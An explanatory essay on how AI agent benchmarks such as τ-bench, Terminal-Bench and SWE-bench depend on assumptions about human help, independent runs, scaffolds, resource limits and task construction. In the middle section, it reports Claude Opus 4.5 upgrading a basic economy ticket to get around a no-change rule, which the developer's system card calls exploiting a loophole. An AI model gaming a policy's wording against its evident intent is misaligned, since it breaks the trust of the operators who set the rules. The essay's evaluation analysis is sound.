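# The Assumptions Behind AI Agent Evaluations: Autonomy, Independence and Task Construction

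## What an agent evaluation assumes

An agent evaluation is a test in which an AI agent carries out tasks with tools and an evaluator scores the results. The agent is a language model together with the software that lets it act over many steps, for instance by running commands, searching a database or writing to a customer. AI developers publish these scores when they release a model, and businesses and public bodies use them to help decide whether to deploy an agent. The score is little more than a count of passes. Drawing conclusions about the agent from it requires assumptions about how much help the agent had, whether its attempts count as separate evidence, and whether the tasks measure the ability in question.

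### From instruction to score

One small job shows all the parts of an agent evaluation. A customer with an economy ticket wants to fly two days later than booked, and an airline's service agent has to handle the request under a written policy. The job is invented, but its rules and setup come from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark, or fixed set of tasks with a common scoring method.

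The environment is whatever the agent can act on, in this case a database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent has no direct access to the database and must use thirteen tools, six of which can change its contents. The model's instructions include the policy, under which the agent may move an economy passenger to other flights on the same route but may not change the flights on a basic economy ticket. Before any change, the agent must list the details and get an explicit "yes", and the customer must name a gift card or credit card for the payment or refund. The booking software does not enforce the rules on flight changes, so an agent that overlooks them can make a forbidden change without getting an error.

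The task has two parts, both hidden from the agent. One is an instruction for the simulated user, a second language model that plays the customer. This instruction specifies who she is, what she wants and which card she prefers. The other part is the answer key, which lists the database changes that a correct run makes and any facts the agent has to tell her. The instruction must specify her wishes precisely enough that only one final database is correct under the policy.

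A run is one attempt at the task. The test harness, which is the evaluator's software, loads the database and starts the agent, and the simulated customer makes her request. The agent looks up the reservation, checks the fare class against the policy, searches for flights leaving two days later, quotes the new itinerary, and asks her to confirm and give a payment card. She answers, the agent calls the tool that changes the booking, and she ends the conversation. The grader, in this case a short program, then compares the final database with the one that the answer key produces and searches the agent's messages for the required facts. Each check yields 0 or 1, and the result is their product, so failing either check fails the run. The agent's claim that it succeeded does not affect the score. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses almost the same example to distinguish the message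 "Your flight has been booked" from the outcome, which is whether the reservation exists in the database.

The scaffold connects the model to the environment through prompts, tools and a control loop that feeds each tool's result back to the model. τ-bench uses a simple scaffold in which the model either writes to the customer or calls a tool at every turn, up to a limit of 30 actions. As Anthropic points out, a score always reflects the model and the scaffold together, even when a headline mentions only the model.

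The last step is to combine the runs. The simulated customer words her messages differently each time, so the same agent may pass a task on Monday and fail it on Tuesday, and evaluators run each task several times. The usual aggregate score is the average pass rate across tasks. For work that has to go right every time, Yao and colleagues added pass^k, the probability that an agent passes the same task in all of *k* independent runs. If a task has *n* runs and *c* of them pass, the estimate for that task is

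$$\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

and the benchmark's figure is the average of these over all tasks. With six passes in eight runs, a task's ordinary pass rate is 75%, but its pass^2 is 15/28, or about 54%. The gap can be large. In 2024 the model GPT-4o passed more than 60% of τ-bench's retail tasks on average, while its pass^8 was below 25%.

### The benchmarks that recur

τ-bench has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, all of them conversations with a simulated customer under a written policy. Its successor, τ²-bench, adds 114 telecom tasks in which, as *MUA-RL* (2025) describes them, the customer can use tools as well, much as a caller to technical support has to press buttons on her own device. The arrangement has become a common pattern: *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) lists the same parts (a domain with its tools, database, policy and tasks) for several recent tests of conversational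 agents.

SWE-bench gives an agent the code of a real software project and a bug report filed on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and the agent has to fix the bug. In SWE-bench Verified, people have vetted the grading tests, and a fix passes only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking the ones that already worked. SWE-bench Pro applies the same idea to longer engineering tasks.

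Terminal-Bench tests agents on command-line tasks, such as building the Linux kernel from source or training a machine-learning model. Version 2.0 has 89 hand-made tasks. According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), each comes with an instruction, a sealed software environment, a set of tests and a reference solution that shows the task can be done.

Terminal-Bench also illustrates how loosely the field uses the word "harness". The benchmark ships with a standard scaffold, Terminus 2, and a separate test harness, Harbor. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) applies the word to Harbor, whereas Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* applies it to Terminus 2. A reader who confuses the two will misunderstand what an evaluator held fixed.

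### Validity belongs to the claim

Validity is more useful as a measure of how well evidence supports a particular claim than as a fixed property of a benchmark. For example, the 35% score on the airline tasks may be good evidence that an agent is not ready to work unsupervised under this policy, but poor evidence of how well it understands airline rules in general.

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) says that justified confidence in a system requires a claim, evidence, and an argument for why the test evidence applies to the system in use. Testers gather evidence from a particular version of the system, under particular conditions, at sampled points and with chosen measures, and each of these has to correspond to the real situation. Richard, Frase and colleagues worry about cases where the claim and the evidence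 are both in order but nobody has examined the argument connecting them. The same worry applies almost unchanged to civilian benchmarks, since scores are usually published without any such argument.

What such an argument would have to cover is the subject of Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*. They describe a chain of inferences that runs from the score to the agent's capability, and from capability to usefulness in the real world. (A further branch runs from capability to safe deployment, because an agent can reach a correct result by dangerous steps.)

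Internal validity is the link between score and capability. It holds when agents with high scores are capable and agents with low scores are not. It can fail because a shortcut inflates scores, or because a missing tool or an overly strict grader lowers them.

External validity concerns whether a measured capability carries over to real use. An agent may have the ability that a benchmark measures and still disappoint at work, because the work differs from the test. In τ-bench, some simulated customers press the agent to break the policy. On 13 such airline tasks, Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although their pass^5 scores were roughly equal. With only 13 tasks the ratio is rough, but the difference would matter to an airline whose customers argue, and the pass^5 scores don't show it. *TerminalWorld* (2026) raises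 a similar doubt about existing command-line tasks, which often differ from what developers routinely do, so a high score may not carry over to that work.

Whether a flaw threatens internal or external validity depends on the claim, so an evaluator has to write the claim down before she can tell which problem she has. Kirgis and colleagues show this with a limit on tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. Suppose a cybersecurity test stops the agent when it reaches a low token limit. If the claim is about the agent's general capacity for cyberattacks, the limit threatens internal validity, because the score may understate that capacity. If the claim is about this model with this scaffold and this limit, the result is fair, and the question for external validity is whether anyone outside the test would work under the same limit. The same reasoning applies to τ-bench's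 limit of 30 actions.

Construct validity concerns whether an evaluation measures the ability that the evaluator says it measures. Kirgis and colleagues treat it as part of internal validity and ask for a clearly specified target, necessary and sufficient conditions for success, and a stable environment that is fair to the agent on a common-sense reading of the task. τ-bench is meant to test, among other things, whether agents follow written rules, so Yao and colleagues reran its tasks without the policy. GPT-4o's score fell from 33.2% to 10.8% on the airline tasks, but only from 61.2% to 56.8% on the retail tasks. Most of its retail passes evidently did not need the policy, since the shop's rules are close to common sense. The model's retail score was therefore decent evidence that it could handle orders through tools but weak evidence that it followed rules, even though the benchmark, grader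 and agent were the same in both domains.

### The three assumptions

For a score to support a claim about an agent's ability, three things have to hold.

- Autonomy: the agent had the help that the claim presupposes, no less and no more. Help includes answers from people as well as tools, software, time and tokens.
- Independence: runs and tasks count as separate evidence. No run alters another's starting conditions or result. Once the agent and the task are fixed, learning that one run failed should not change the odds for the next. Across tasks, twenty that all turn on one rule are not worth twenty that turn on different rules.
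- Task construction: an agent can pass each task if and only if it has the ability in question. The "if" protects capable agents from impossible tasks and wrong answer keys, and the "only if" keeps incapable agents from passing by luck or by a shortcut. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, divide this condition into task validity, which concerns the task itself, and outcome validity, which concerns the grader.

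In the airline example, suppose the customer's run is recorded as a zero even though the agent is able to change a ticket.

The evaluator may have left out the simulated customer to save money and put the whole request into one opening message, without specifying a card. The agent finds the flights, asks which card to use and whether to go ahead, and gets no reply. The run ends with the booking unchanged, and the grader records a failure even though the policy required the agent to ask. If the claim is that the agent can serve customers, the autonomy assumption is wrong. The fault would instead lie in the construction of the task if the claim were that the agent can complete bookings without further contact, because the message did not give it a card to use.

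An agent can also fail because an earlier run cancelled the customer's reservation and the test harness did not restore the database. The agent truthfully reports that there is no active booking to change, and it scores zero. Because the runs are not independent, the error repeats. Five runs on the same damaged database give five zeros, which look like firm evidence that the agent can't do the task, although a single event caused them all. Leftover changes can also raise a score. If the earlier run had already moved the flight, a later agent that did nothing would leave the database in the state the answer key requires. Anthropic recommends a clean environment for every run for both reasons.

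The remaining possibility is that whoever wrote the answer key listed a refusal as the correct result, although the policy allows economy tickets to be changed. The agent makes the change, its final database differs from the expected one, and the run fails.

A similar case arose on τ²-bench, in a task involving a basic economy ticket where the answer key called for a refusal. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, instead upgraded the cabin, which the policy allowed, and then changed the flights, which the policy allowed on the upgraded ticket. It failed the task. In the launch announcement, Anthropic called the solution legitimate and attributed the failure to a benchmark that had not accounted for it. But in passages from the system card (its report on the model's testing) that thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.5*, the company describes the behaviour as exploiting a loophole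 and reports that it disappeared once the policy explicitly ruled out every route to a modification.

Both descriptions are defensible, and a developer has an obvious interest in the more favorable one. The zero is wrong if the test is meant to measure whether the agent can find a solution that the written rules allow. If the test is meant to measure whether the agent respects what the airline evidently wanted, the zero may be right, but then the policy should have stated that intention, since the agent had only the text to go by.

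Estimates of how often a faulty task causes a recorded failure depend on who checks and how thoroughly. Yao and colleagues read 40 failed retail runs by GPT-4o and traced four to typos or ambiguities in the simulated customer's instructions, which they then fixed, and the other 36 to the agent. Two years later, Kirgis and colleagues reviewed the 50 airline tasks and found faults in 25.

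## How much help from people the test allows

The airline agent failed because it asked which card to use and the evaluator had not arranged for anyone to answer. Whoever runs a test has to decide who supplies the facts missing from the instructions, who approves risky actions, who corrects mistakes and who decides that the work is finished. Each of these jobs can go to a person, a simulated user or the agent itself. Two evaluators who give the same agent the same task but assign these jobs differently can report pass rates that differ by tens of percentage points.

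### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developer designed it to operate without the user's involvement. On this definition, autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent that must consult its user before every action has much less autonomy than a mediocre one that runs unattended on simple jobs.

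Their scale has five levels, each named after the user's role. They illustrate it with one request, for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, which they give to the same model with the same tools at every level.

| Level | User's role | How the work goes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests search terms and summarises reports on request. |
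| 2 | Collaborator | User and agent divide the plan between them, and the user can take over any part of the agent's work. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks the user which literature to pursue and whether its sources are reliable. |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone until it needs a password or a sign-off, or meets an obstacle that it cannot get past. |
| 5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report. The user can read its log and switch it off, nothing more. |

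τ-bench's airline agent sits somewhere near level 4, since the policy makes it wait for the customer's "yes" before any change. If the evaluator removes the customer, the test runs at level 5, with a policy written for a lower level.

A developer can change an agent's level of autonomy without changing its capabilities, so a pass rate alone isn't enough to determine that level. Feng and colleagues therefore propose an assisted evaluation, in which a helper (a person or another AI agent) is available and records every intervention.

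1. The evaluator sets a pass threshold and runs the agent on the tasks without help. An agent that meets the threshold is at level 5.
2. If the agent falls short, the evaluator repeats the tasks with a helper who only approves or rejects what the agent proposes. In later rounds the helper acts as a consultant, then as a collaborator, and finally as an operator.
3. The rounds stop once the agent meets the threshold. The helper's record shows how much involvement that took, and this minimum determines the level.

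If the threshold is 80%, an agent that passes 55% of the tasks alone, 70% with an approver and 85% with a consultant is at level 3. Identifying a level 1 agent takes five rounds, which is expensive, so Feng and colleagues suggest starting at the level the evaluator expects and adding or removing help from there.

The proposal is a sketch and has gaps. Each extra round also gives the agent another attempt, so an erratic agent may cross the threshold by luck, and its success will be attributed to the helper. The procedure also assumes that more help never hurts.

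The results in *HAS-BENCH* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) suggest that this is roughly true on average but often false for a particular task. Five models, all now old, attempted 397 tasks both alone and with GPT-4.1 simulating a human who worked as an equal partner. The partner raised the pass rate by 8.4 points on average. GPT-4.1 itself gained 16.9 points as the agent, while the small model Llama-3.1-8B gained nothing, apparently because it could not use what the partner told it. Even GPT-4.1 did worse with a partner on the 31 airline tasks, passing three instead of five.

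Wu and colleagues then compared the equal partner with one who volunteers information unasked at a fixed point. Across 145 coding and research tasks, switching to the more active partner turned 27 of GPT-4.1's failures into passes and 13 of its passes into failures. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since each result comes from a single run. Still, "the least help needed" is clearer for a whole set of tasks than for any one task. Wu and colleagues left customer service out of this comparison because the customer has facts that the agent can't get elsewhere, so a run without the customer is hard to interpret.

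### Instructions with something missing

People matter most to an agent when its instructions are incomplete. Vague instructions in a benchmark are usually a construction defect, but Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-BENCH*, introduced them on purpose to measure how much they hurt performance. They adapted 48 tasks, 28 from Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 20 from Harness-Bench, and prepared seven versions of each. One version has full instructions. In each of the other six, the goal, the context or the constraints are either ambiguous or missing.

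In the full version of a file-counting task, for example, the agent is asked for a precise line count. In the ambiguous version, it is asked for a suitable summary. In the version without a goal, it is told which input file to use but not what to produce from it. Context includes which of several data sources is authoritative. Constraints are rules about what the agent may touch and what needs permission.

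Each of five models ran in four scaffolds, giving 20 model-scaffold pairs. Each pair attempted every version of every task three times, for a total of 20,160 runs of up to 300 seconds each. The grader checks completion (the right output, reached through the required steps) separately from compliance (no broken constraints), and a run must pass both to succeed. It grades all seven versions against the full instructions, whether or not the agent saw them. The table gives percentages of runs, averaged over the 20 pairs. Its last column is an estimate, explained below.

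| Instructions | Completion | Compliance | Success | Estimated success with replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 | 31.6 |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 36.6 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 | 34.4 |
| Context missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 29.1 |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 36.8 |
| Constraints missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 3.2 |

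Averaged over the ambiguous and missing versions, unclear goals cut completion by 57.2 points, while unclear constraints cut it by only 2.1 points but cut compliance by 73.0. An agent gets stuck if it doesn't know what to produce, but it carries on and breaks a rule it doesn't know about. Huang and colleagues stress that unclear context added about 66,600 tokens per run, probably because agents searched through candidate sources. But it also cut completion by about 51 points, nearly as much as unclear goals did.

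The models' ranking with full instructions was also a poor guide to which did best when instructions were incomplete. Of the five models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the two highest success rates with full instructions but the two lowest over the six incomplete versions.

### Questions that nobody answers

Agents in this experiment could ask for clarification, but they never got a reply. If an agent stopped to wait for one, the grader recorded the task as incomplete, although Huang and colleagues accept that waiting may have been the right thing to do. They did not use a simulated user because its way of answering would have suited some agents better than others.

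Instead, they estimated what replies would have been worth. For a single run, let *J* be 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed, and let *C* be 1 if the agent asked at least one question and 0 if it asked none. Let *F* be the success rate of the same model in the same scaffold on the same task with full instructions. The adjusted result is

$$J^{\text{clar}} = (1 - C)\,J + C\,F$$

The formula keeps a run's result if the agent asked no question, and otherwise replaces it with *F*, the agent's success rate with full instructions. The estimated gain is the average of $J^{\text{clar}} - J$ over all runs. Suppose an agent attempts an incomplete task three times. In the first run it asks a question and fails, in the second it guesses and fails, and in the third it guesses and succeeds. With full instructions it succeeds two times out of three. The formula changes the first run's score from 0 to 2/3,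 so the average rises from 1/3 to 5/9.

The formula rests on two assumptions, which Huang and colleagues state. The first is that the reply restores all the missing information, and the second is that the agent then performs as if it had known everything from the start. Both favor the agent. The formula treats even a question about a trivial detail as if it had received a complete answer, and it ignores any rule the agent broke before asking. Real users also sometimes answer late or wrongly. However, the formula also leaves out questions that an agent would have asked if it had been told that someone was there to answer.

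Even on these terms, replies help with only some of the problems. Success with a missing goal roughly triples, from 12.5% to 36.6%, but with unclear constraints it rises by about three points, since agents seldom asked about those. (An agent that has no idea a rule exists has nothing to ask about.)

The scaffold also greatly affected how often agents asked questions. In NullClaw, they asked in 26.6% of the runs with incomplete instructions, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three scaffolds. NullClaw trails OpenAI's Codex by 2.3 points in measured success but leads it by 6.4 points in the estimate. If the estimate is roughly right, an evaluator's decision not to answer questions may determine which of the two ranks higher.

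### Rules that nobody stated

None of the 2,880 runs with missing constraints succeeded. Agents finished the task slightly more often than they did with full instructions, but every finished run broke a rule the agent had never seen.

That zero is fair if the claim is about the harm to a user who leaves out a rule. Someone who forgets to say that a store of credentials is off limits still ends up with an agent that has opened it. But the zero means little as a measure of the agents' ability unless a capable agent could have worked out the unstated rule. None of 20 quite different systems ever finished a task while following it, which raises the suspicion that it couldn't be worked out.

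There is still a good case for scoring unstated requirements, because people leave much of what they want unsaid. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) gives the example of a user who says "Delete old documents to free up space" and obviously doesn't mean the only copy of a current project. The test has 205 such scenarios. The agent must be able to discover each hidden requirement by looking around, and two independent experts must agree that the requirement reflects what people commonly expect. A scenario is kept only if at least one leading model passes it and at least one fails. The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, met all the requirements in 48.3% of the scenarios.

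Evaluators can learn something about an agent from a scenario it fails, since reviewers judged the requirement fair and another model met it. But Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept revising scenarios until a model failed, so the overall rate of 48.3% is not an estimate of how often agents respect unspoken wishes in ordinary work.

### The same task with and without a user

*REALCLI* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the comparison directly on 101 command-line tasks. Each task has two modes with the same goal, environment and grader. In one mode, the agent gets full instructions at the start and works alone. In the other, a simulated user starts with a partial request and gives the rest in pieces, some when the agent asks and some unprompted. A script sets what the user says and what triggers it. The script also includes incidents, such as the user changing a requirement halfway through or asking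 for an archive that would include sensitive files.

Each of the eleven models ran in three scaffolds, making 33 model-scaffold pairs. The pass rates in the results table average 46.8% with full instructions and 47.0% with the user, but individual pairs changed much more. In the Codex scaffold, Qwen3.8 Max rose from 45.5% to 61.2%, while GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 58.5% to 49.5%, going from 12 points ahead of Claude Opus 5 to 6 behind. Liu and colleagues attribute the gains to models asking questions and taking in corrections, and the losses to models rushing into the task with partial information.

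They also matched the runs in one scaffold, Claude Code, and found that 17.9% went from failure to success when the user was present and 18.5% went from success to failure. Agents vary from run to run, so some of these changes would have happened even if the user's presence had no effect.

The equal averages suggest that agents do about as well overall when they get instructions in instalments as when they get them all at once. They don't show that users are no help, because the user's messages are designed to add up to the same specification that the solitary agent gets at the start. The user also adds complications, and the time limit with a user is ten hours instead of six.

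Other benchmarks vary whether the agent can work with a user, and the effect differs between them. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) is a version of SWE-bench Verified with underspecified instructions, in which some agents can question a user and others can't. Interaction improved performance by up to 74% over the setting without it, although models had trouble telling which instructions were incomplete. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) compares two modes on its telecom tasks, one without a user and one with shared control, where the agent has to guide a customer through using her own tools. Scores dropped significantly under shared control. Because the agent has to reason through the task in both modes, the drop gives some idea of how much performance it loses through communication and coordination.

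These results are consistent because the user plays a different role in each. The score rises when the user has information the agent lacks, stays about the same when the user only gives out gradually what the agent would otherwise have had from the start, and falls when the agent has to work the controls through the user. The description "with a user" is therefore too vague for readers to interpret a test's score.

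A pass with a user present is also weak evidence that the agent treated the user well. Liu and colleagues scored this separately, checking whether the agent kept the user informed, took redirection, recovered from errors, was honest about risks and asked before dangerous steps. Of the successful runs with a user, 91.0% failed at least one applicable check. Agents passed 98.8% of the scenarios in which requirements changed one after another, but only 54.4% of those testing whether they still followed earlier constraints, and 29.3% of those with conflicting instructions.

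This benchmark counts a type of scenario towards the collaboration score only if the agent passes it at least 75% of the time. The joint score multiplies the collaboration score by the pass rate, which lowers it further. The abstract gives the best average as 49.2%, but the introduction gives 52.7%. The 49.2% figure is the mean of nine columns in the results table, including three joint scores, so it isn't a pass rate. The highest pass rate in the table is 65.4%, for Claude Opus 5 with full instructions in the Terminus 2 scaffold.

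### Whose skill the score reflects

When a test includes a helper, the score partly reflects the helper's contribution. *JarvisBench* (Chen and Chen, 2026) shows how large that contribution can be by comparing the same agents working alone and with a second model as a go-between. The go-between watches the work, notices when it reaches a decision that only the user can make, asks a simulated user one focused question and passes on the answer. Agents earn up to 100 points per task for meeting a list of checkpoints.

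With GPT-5.6 Sol as the go-between, agents gained between 4.9 and 28.2 points, with an average of at most one question per task. Some of the gain comes from the scoring, because certain checkpoints cover the user's own preferences, which an agent working alone can only guess. Help also changed the ranking. On the 20 single-agent tasks, six agents scored between 51.0 and 59.0 alone and between 62.1 and 83.1 with help, and Sol fell from third to last.

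Chen and Chen then kept Claude Opus 4.8 as the agent and changed the go-between. The agent scored 83.1 on the single-agent tasks with Sol as the go-between and 70.4 with a second copy of Opus 4.8. An evaluator who saw only the final scores might wrongly attribute the difference of nearly 13 points to the agent.

Whether a test finds a benefit from collaboration can also depend on how much the helper knows. In *Measuring the Collaboration, Not the Agent*, Li and Nakahara (2026) simulated an analyst who works with an agent to choose which of 272 factory sensor readings to chart. The pair did better than either member alone in 34.7% of the settings tested, all with a low-expertise analyst. An analyst who knew at least half of the relevant sensors did better without the agent. Li and Nakahara present the simulation as a check on their measures, not as a finding about human analysts.

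Nearly all of these experiments use simulated users, because people are slow, expensive and hard to schedule 20,000 times. To test how well simulated users stand in for people, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users on the same 165 τ-bench tasks, using the same agent throughout. The simulated users were more alike and more cooperative than the people. They gave more information at the start and pushed back less when a conversation went wrong, and these differences can change how often the agent succeeds. They also often rated the agent higher than people did.

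Simulated customers can make a test too hard as well as too easy, even when they are cooperative. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria played the customer in τ-bench's retail tasks. Compared with tests using these participants, tests with simulated users overestimated the agent's performance on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones, so subtracting a fixed number of points wouldn't correct the scores. The simulation was least accurate for speakers of Indian English and of African American Vernacular English. Switching the model that plays the customer changed the agent's success rate by up to 9 points. Gaps between competing agents are often smaller than that, so a comparison is useful only if every agent faced the same simulated user, and even then the result applies only to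 that user.

### How much people intervene in real work

Evidence from actual use is thinner, and mostly concerns people who work alongside agents. In *KOLAB*, Hayati, Setiani and colleagues (2026) recorded 50 professionals from 40 occupations as they worked with agents, mainly Claude, on problems from their own jobs. Annotators labelled 692 cases of a person acting on the agent's output. The professionals used the output unchanged in 65.9% of cases, changed it in 19.1% and rejected it in 15.0%. Much of this happened outside the chat window. For example, an architect rebuilt a floor plan from Claude in her design software, where the agent couldn't see her do it. Most participants rated both the collaboration and the results highly, so agents seem able to do useful work even when about a third of their output needs repair or replacement. That rate would be more of a problem for an agent with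 nobody there to fix its output.

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Because the definition includes human direction, the system's successes are evidence of what researchers and agents achieve together, not of what the agents do alone. The amount of direction can also vary widely. An agent is at level 4 of Feng and colleagues' scale if a researcher only signs off on risky steps, but at level 2 if the researcher regularly takes over work that has gone wrong.

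*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two "shadow evaluations" of agents working without that direction. In each, an agent had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to work on the central question of an unpublished research paper, and that paper's authors graded the result. The agents did all of the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either research question. Two cases can't establish a rate, but they suggest one reason an agent can look so different with and without that direction: a research intern's supervisor chooses a well-defined task beforehand, and nobody did so in these cases.

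### What a test without help can support

Because so much depends on the helper, there are good reasons to test agents without one. Other laboratories can repeat an unassisted test without recruiting people or matching a simulated user's model and script. The go-between's skill affected the score in Chen and Chen's experiment, and an unassisted test avoids this problem. It also directly examines how an agent acts without supervision, whereas a helper who vetoes bad actions would hide how often the agent attempts them. Unassisted tests are also relevant to forecasts that AI systems will soon automate AI research, because those forecasts depend on what agents can do without a researcher to redirect them.

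These advantages hold only for tasks that an agent can do alone. If a task requires the agent to ask a person, as the airline agent had to, a low score on a test that doesn't allow this reflects the test's design rather than the agent's ability.

A good unassisted score is weak evidence that an agent will be useful to someone who works with it. It doesn't measure whether the agent asks sensible questions, remembers an earlier instruction after receiving a later one, or stops when told to. The 33 pairs that Liu and colleagues tested had almost the same average pass rate with and without a user, even though their ranking changed greatly and the agents often behaved poorly.

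A bad unassisted score shows only that the agent failed without help. People tend to read more into it, but the agent may still have the ability, which matters for safety. Feng and colleagues point out that several AI companies use autonomous completion of certain tasks, such as an agent earning its own revenue, as a risk threshold. Suppose one agent can earn revenue unaided and another fails only because it needs a person to click "approve". A test without people puts them on opposite sides of the threshold, although in practice they are about equally risky. The same applies to deliberate misuse, where the user wants the agent to succeed and will give whatever approval it needs.

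## Tools, software and budget given to the system

Even when an agent gets no help from people, the evaluator chooses its scaffold, the machine it works on, the company that serves the model, and the limits on time, tokens and memory. The score depends on these choices as well as on the model.

### How much the scaffold matters

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) ran 12 models in five scaffolds on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant for four people from a folder of conflicting emails and saved web pages. Each model-scaffold pair attempted every task three times at each of three levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts. With one pair left out, the study covered 59 pairs and 53,100 runs.

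Averaged over the models, pass rates hardly differ between scaffolds, ranging from 42.9% in Claude Code to 45.2% in OpenClaw. (Several of the paper's authors maintain OpenClaw, but the top four scaffolds are within 0.2 points of each other, so their order means little.) Koc and colleagues attribute 95.7% of the variation in pass rates to the choice of model and 0.4% to the choice of scaffold. The remaining 4.0% comes from chance and from how well particular models and scaffolds suit each other.

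These shares depend heavily on which models are in the test. The models' average pass rates range from 18.8% to 62.5%, and a range that wide makes other factors look small. Among the five best models, the model's share drops to 65.6% and the scaffold's rises to 16.5%. The best and worst scaffolds for one of these models are typically 9.9 points apart, compared with 15.2 points between the best and worst of the five models in one scaffold. Someone choosing among leading models therefore has good reason to consider the scaffold too.

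The order of the top models also changes with the scaffold. GPT-6 Astra beats Claude Fable 5.2 by 4.3 points in the scaffold Pi but loses to it by 7.6 points in Claude Code. Huang and colleagues tested five models with each of four scaffolds and also found that rankings depended on which model was paired with which scaffold.

Switching scaffolds changed scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking, according to a newsletter post on why benchmarking is hard from Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently of the developers.

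### Failures that look like lack of ability

Comparing whole scaffolds can't show which part caused a difference, because the prompt, the tools and the software all change at once, though the logs sometimes help narrow it down. In ShellBench, Muse Wonder Full passed 56.0% of its runs in Pi but only 38.1% in Claude Code, where 18.9% of its runs failed every criterion. Koc and colleagues infer that the agent left no files in those runs, which almost never happened with the same model in the other scaffolds. If those runs had passed as often as the rest, the Claude Code score would have been about 47%, so roughly half of the gap may come from runs that produced no files.

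A missing tool is the simplest way for a setup to make a capable agent fail. An airline agent that can't search for flights can't move a booking, even if it understands the policy. Kirgis and colleagues, who collected findings from published audits, report that adding missing tools often improved performance by more than 10%, and that errors in using tools accounted for half or more of the failed tasks in some evaluations. An evaluator has to read the log to see whether the agent misused a working tool or the tool was broken.

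The benchmark, the scaffold and the model's provider may each add instructions, and these can also conflict. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which the benchmark's instructions about when to abstain from answering conflicted with the scaffold's prompts, and accuracy fell. The grader records a wrong answer when this happens, just as it would if the agent didn't know the right one.

Memory limits are harder to notice. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that up to 6% of its Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks were failing because of machine errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. Anthropic's system shut down an agent's environment as soon as it exceeded the benchmark's recommended memory, while the official leaderboard's system tolerated brief spikes. Anthropic then ran the same Claude model in the same scaffold under six settings, from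 strict enforcement to no limit.

Machine errors fell from 5.8% under strict enforcement to 2.1% at three times the recommended resources and 0.5% with no limit. Raising resources to up to three times the recommended level didn't change the pass rate by more than chance would explain, because most of the runs that crashed would have failed anyway. Going from three times to no limit raised the pass rate by almost 4 points while machine errors fell by only 1.6 points, so the extra resources were evidently helping agents solve tasks as well as preventing crashes. Between strict enforcement and no limit, the pass rate rose by 6 points.

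For example, on a task that involves fitting a statistical model, some agents begin by installing a large collection of data-science libraries, and under a tight limit they run out of memory before writing any code. Others write the mathematics from scratch, which needs far less memory. Loosening the limit therefore shifts the reward from economy to good use of heavy tools. Both are reasonable to test, but a score is hard to interpret if the evaluator doesn't report the limit. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory added 1.54 points. Anthropic advises readers to be skeptical of leads below 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their setups.

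The company that hosts the model can also cause failures. When Epoch AI ran open models through several hosts, every model's score depended on the host. Some hosts refused requests because of rate limits, some returned empty or truncated answers, and some imposed a lower output limit than they advertised. One host did not receive the correct reasoning-effort setting from the service that relayed the requests, so the model performed the same at all three levels. To show how hosts differ, Epoch AI retried failed requests up to three times and then counted them as wrong answers, but it normally clears such errors before publishing a score. An evaluator who doesn't clear them will attribute the host's errors to the model, especially soon after a release, since hosts handled the newest model noticeably worse than established ones.

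Even the format of the requests matters. Epoch AI reports a claim by the developer MiniMax that its model scored 23 points higher on τ-bench through the company's own interface than through the standard one. In a related case, Koc and colleagues left out their sixtieth pair because the Hermes scaffold, as shipped, could not be set to use only DeepSeek's own servers for a DeepSeek model.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

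Lost context has produced the largest gap. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. The score compares the number of actions the agent takes with the number people take, so it isn't simply the share of games solved. In September 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the benchmark, reported scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for OpenAI's new model on the same private games. ARC Prize had used two scaffolds, which it calls the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter harness.

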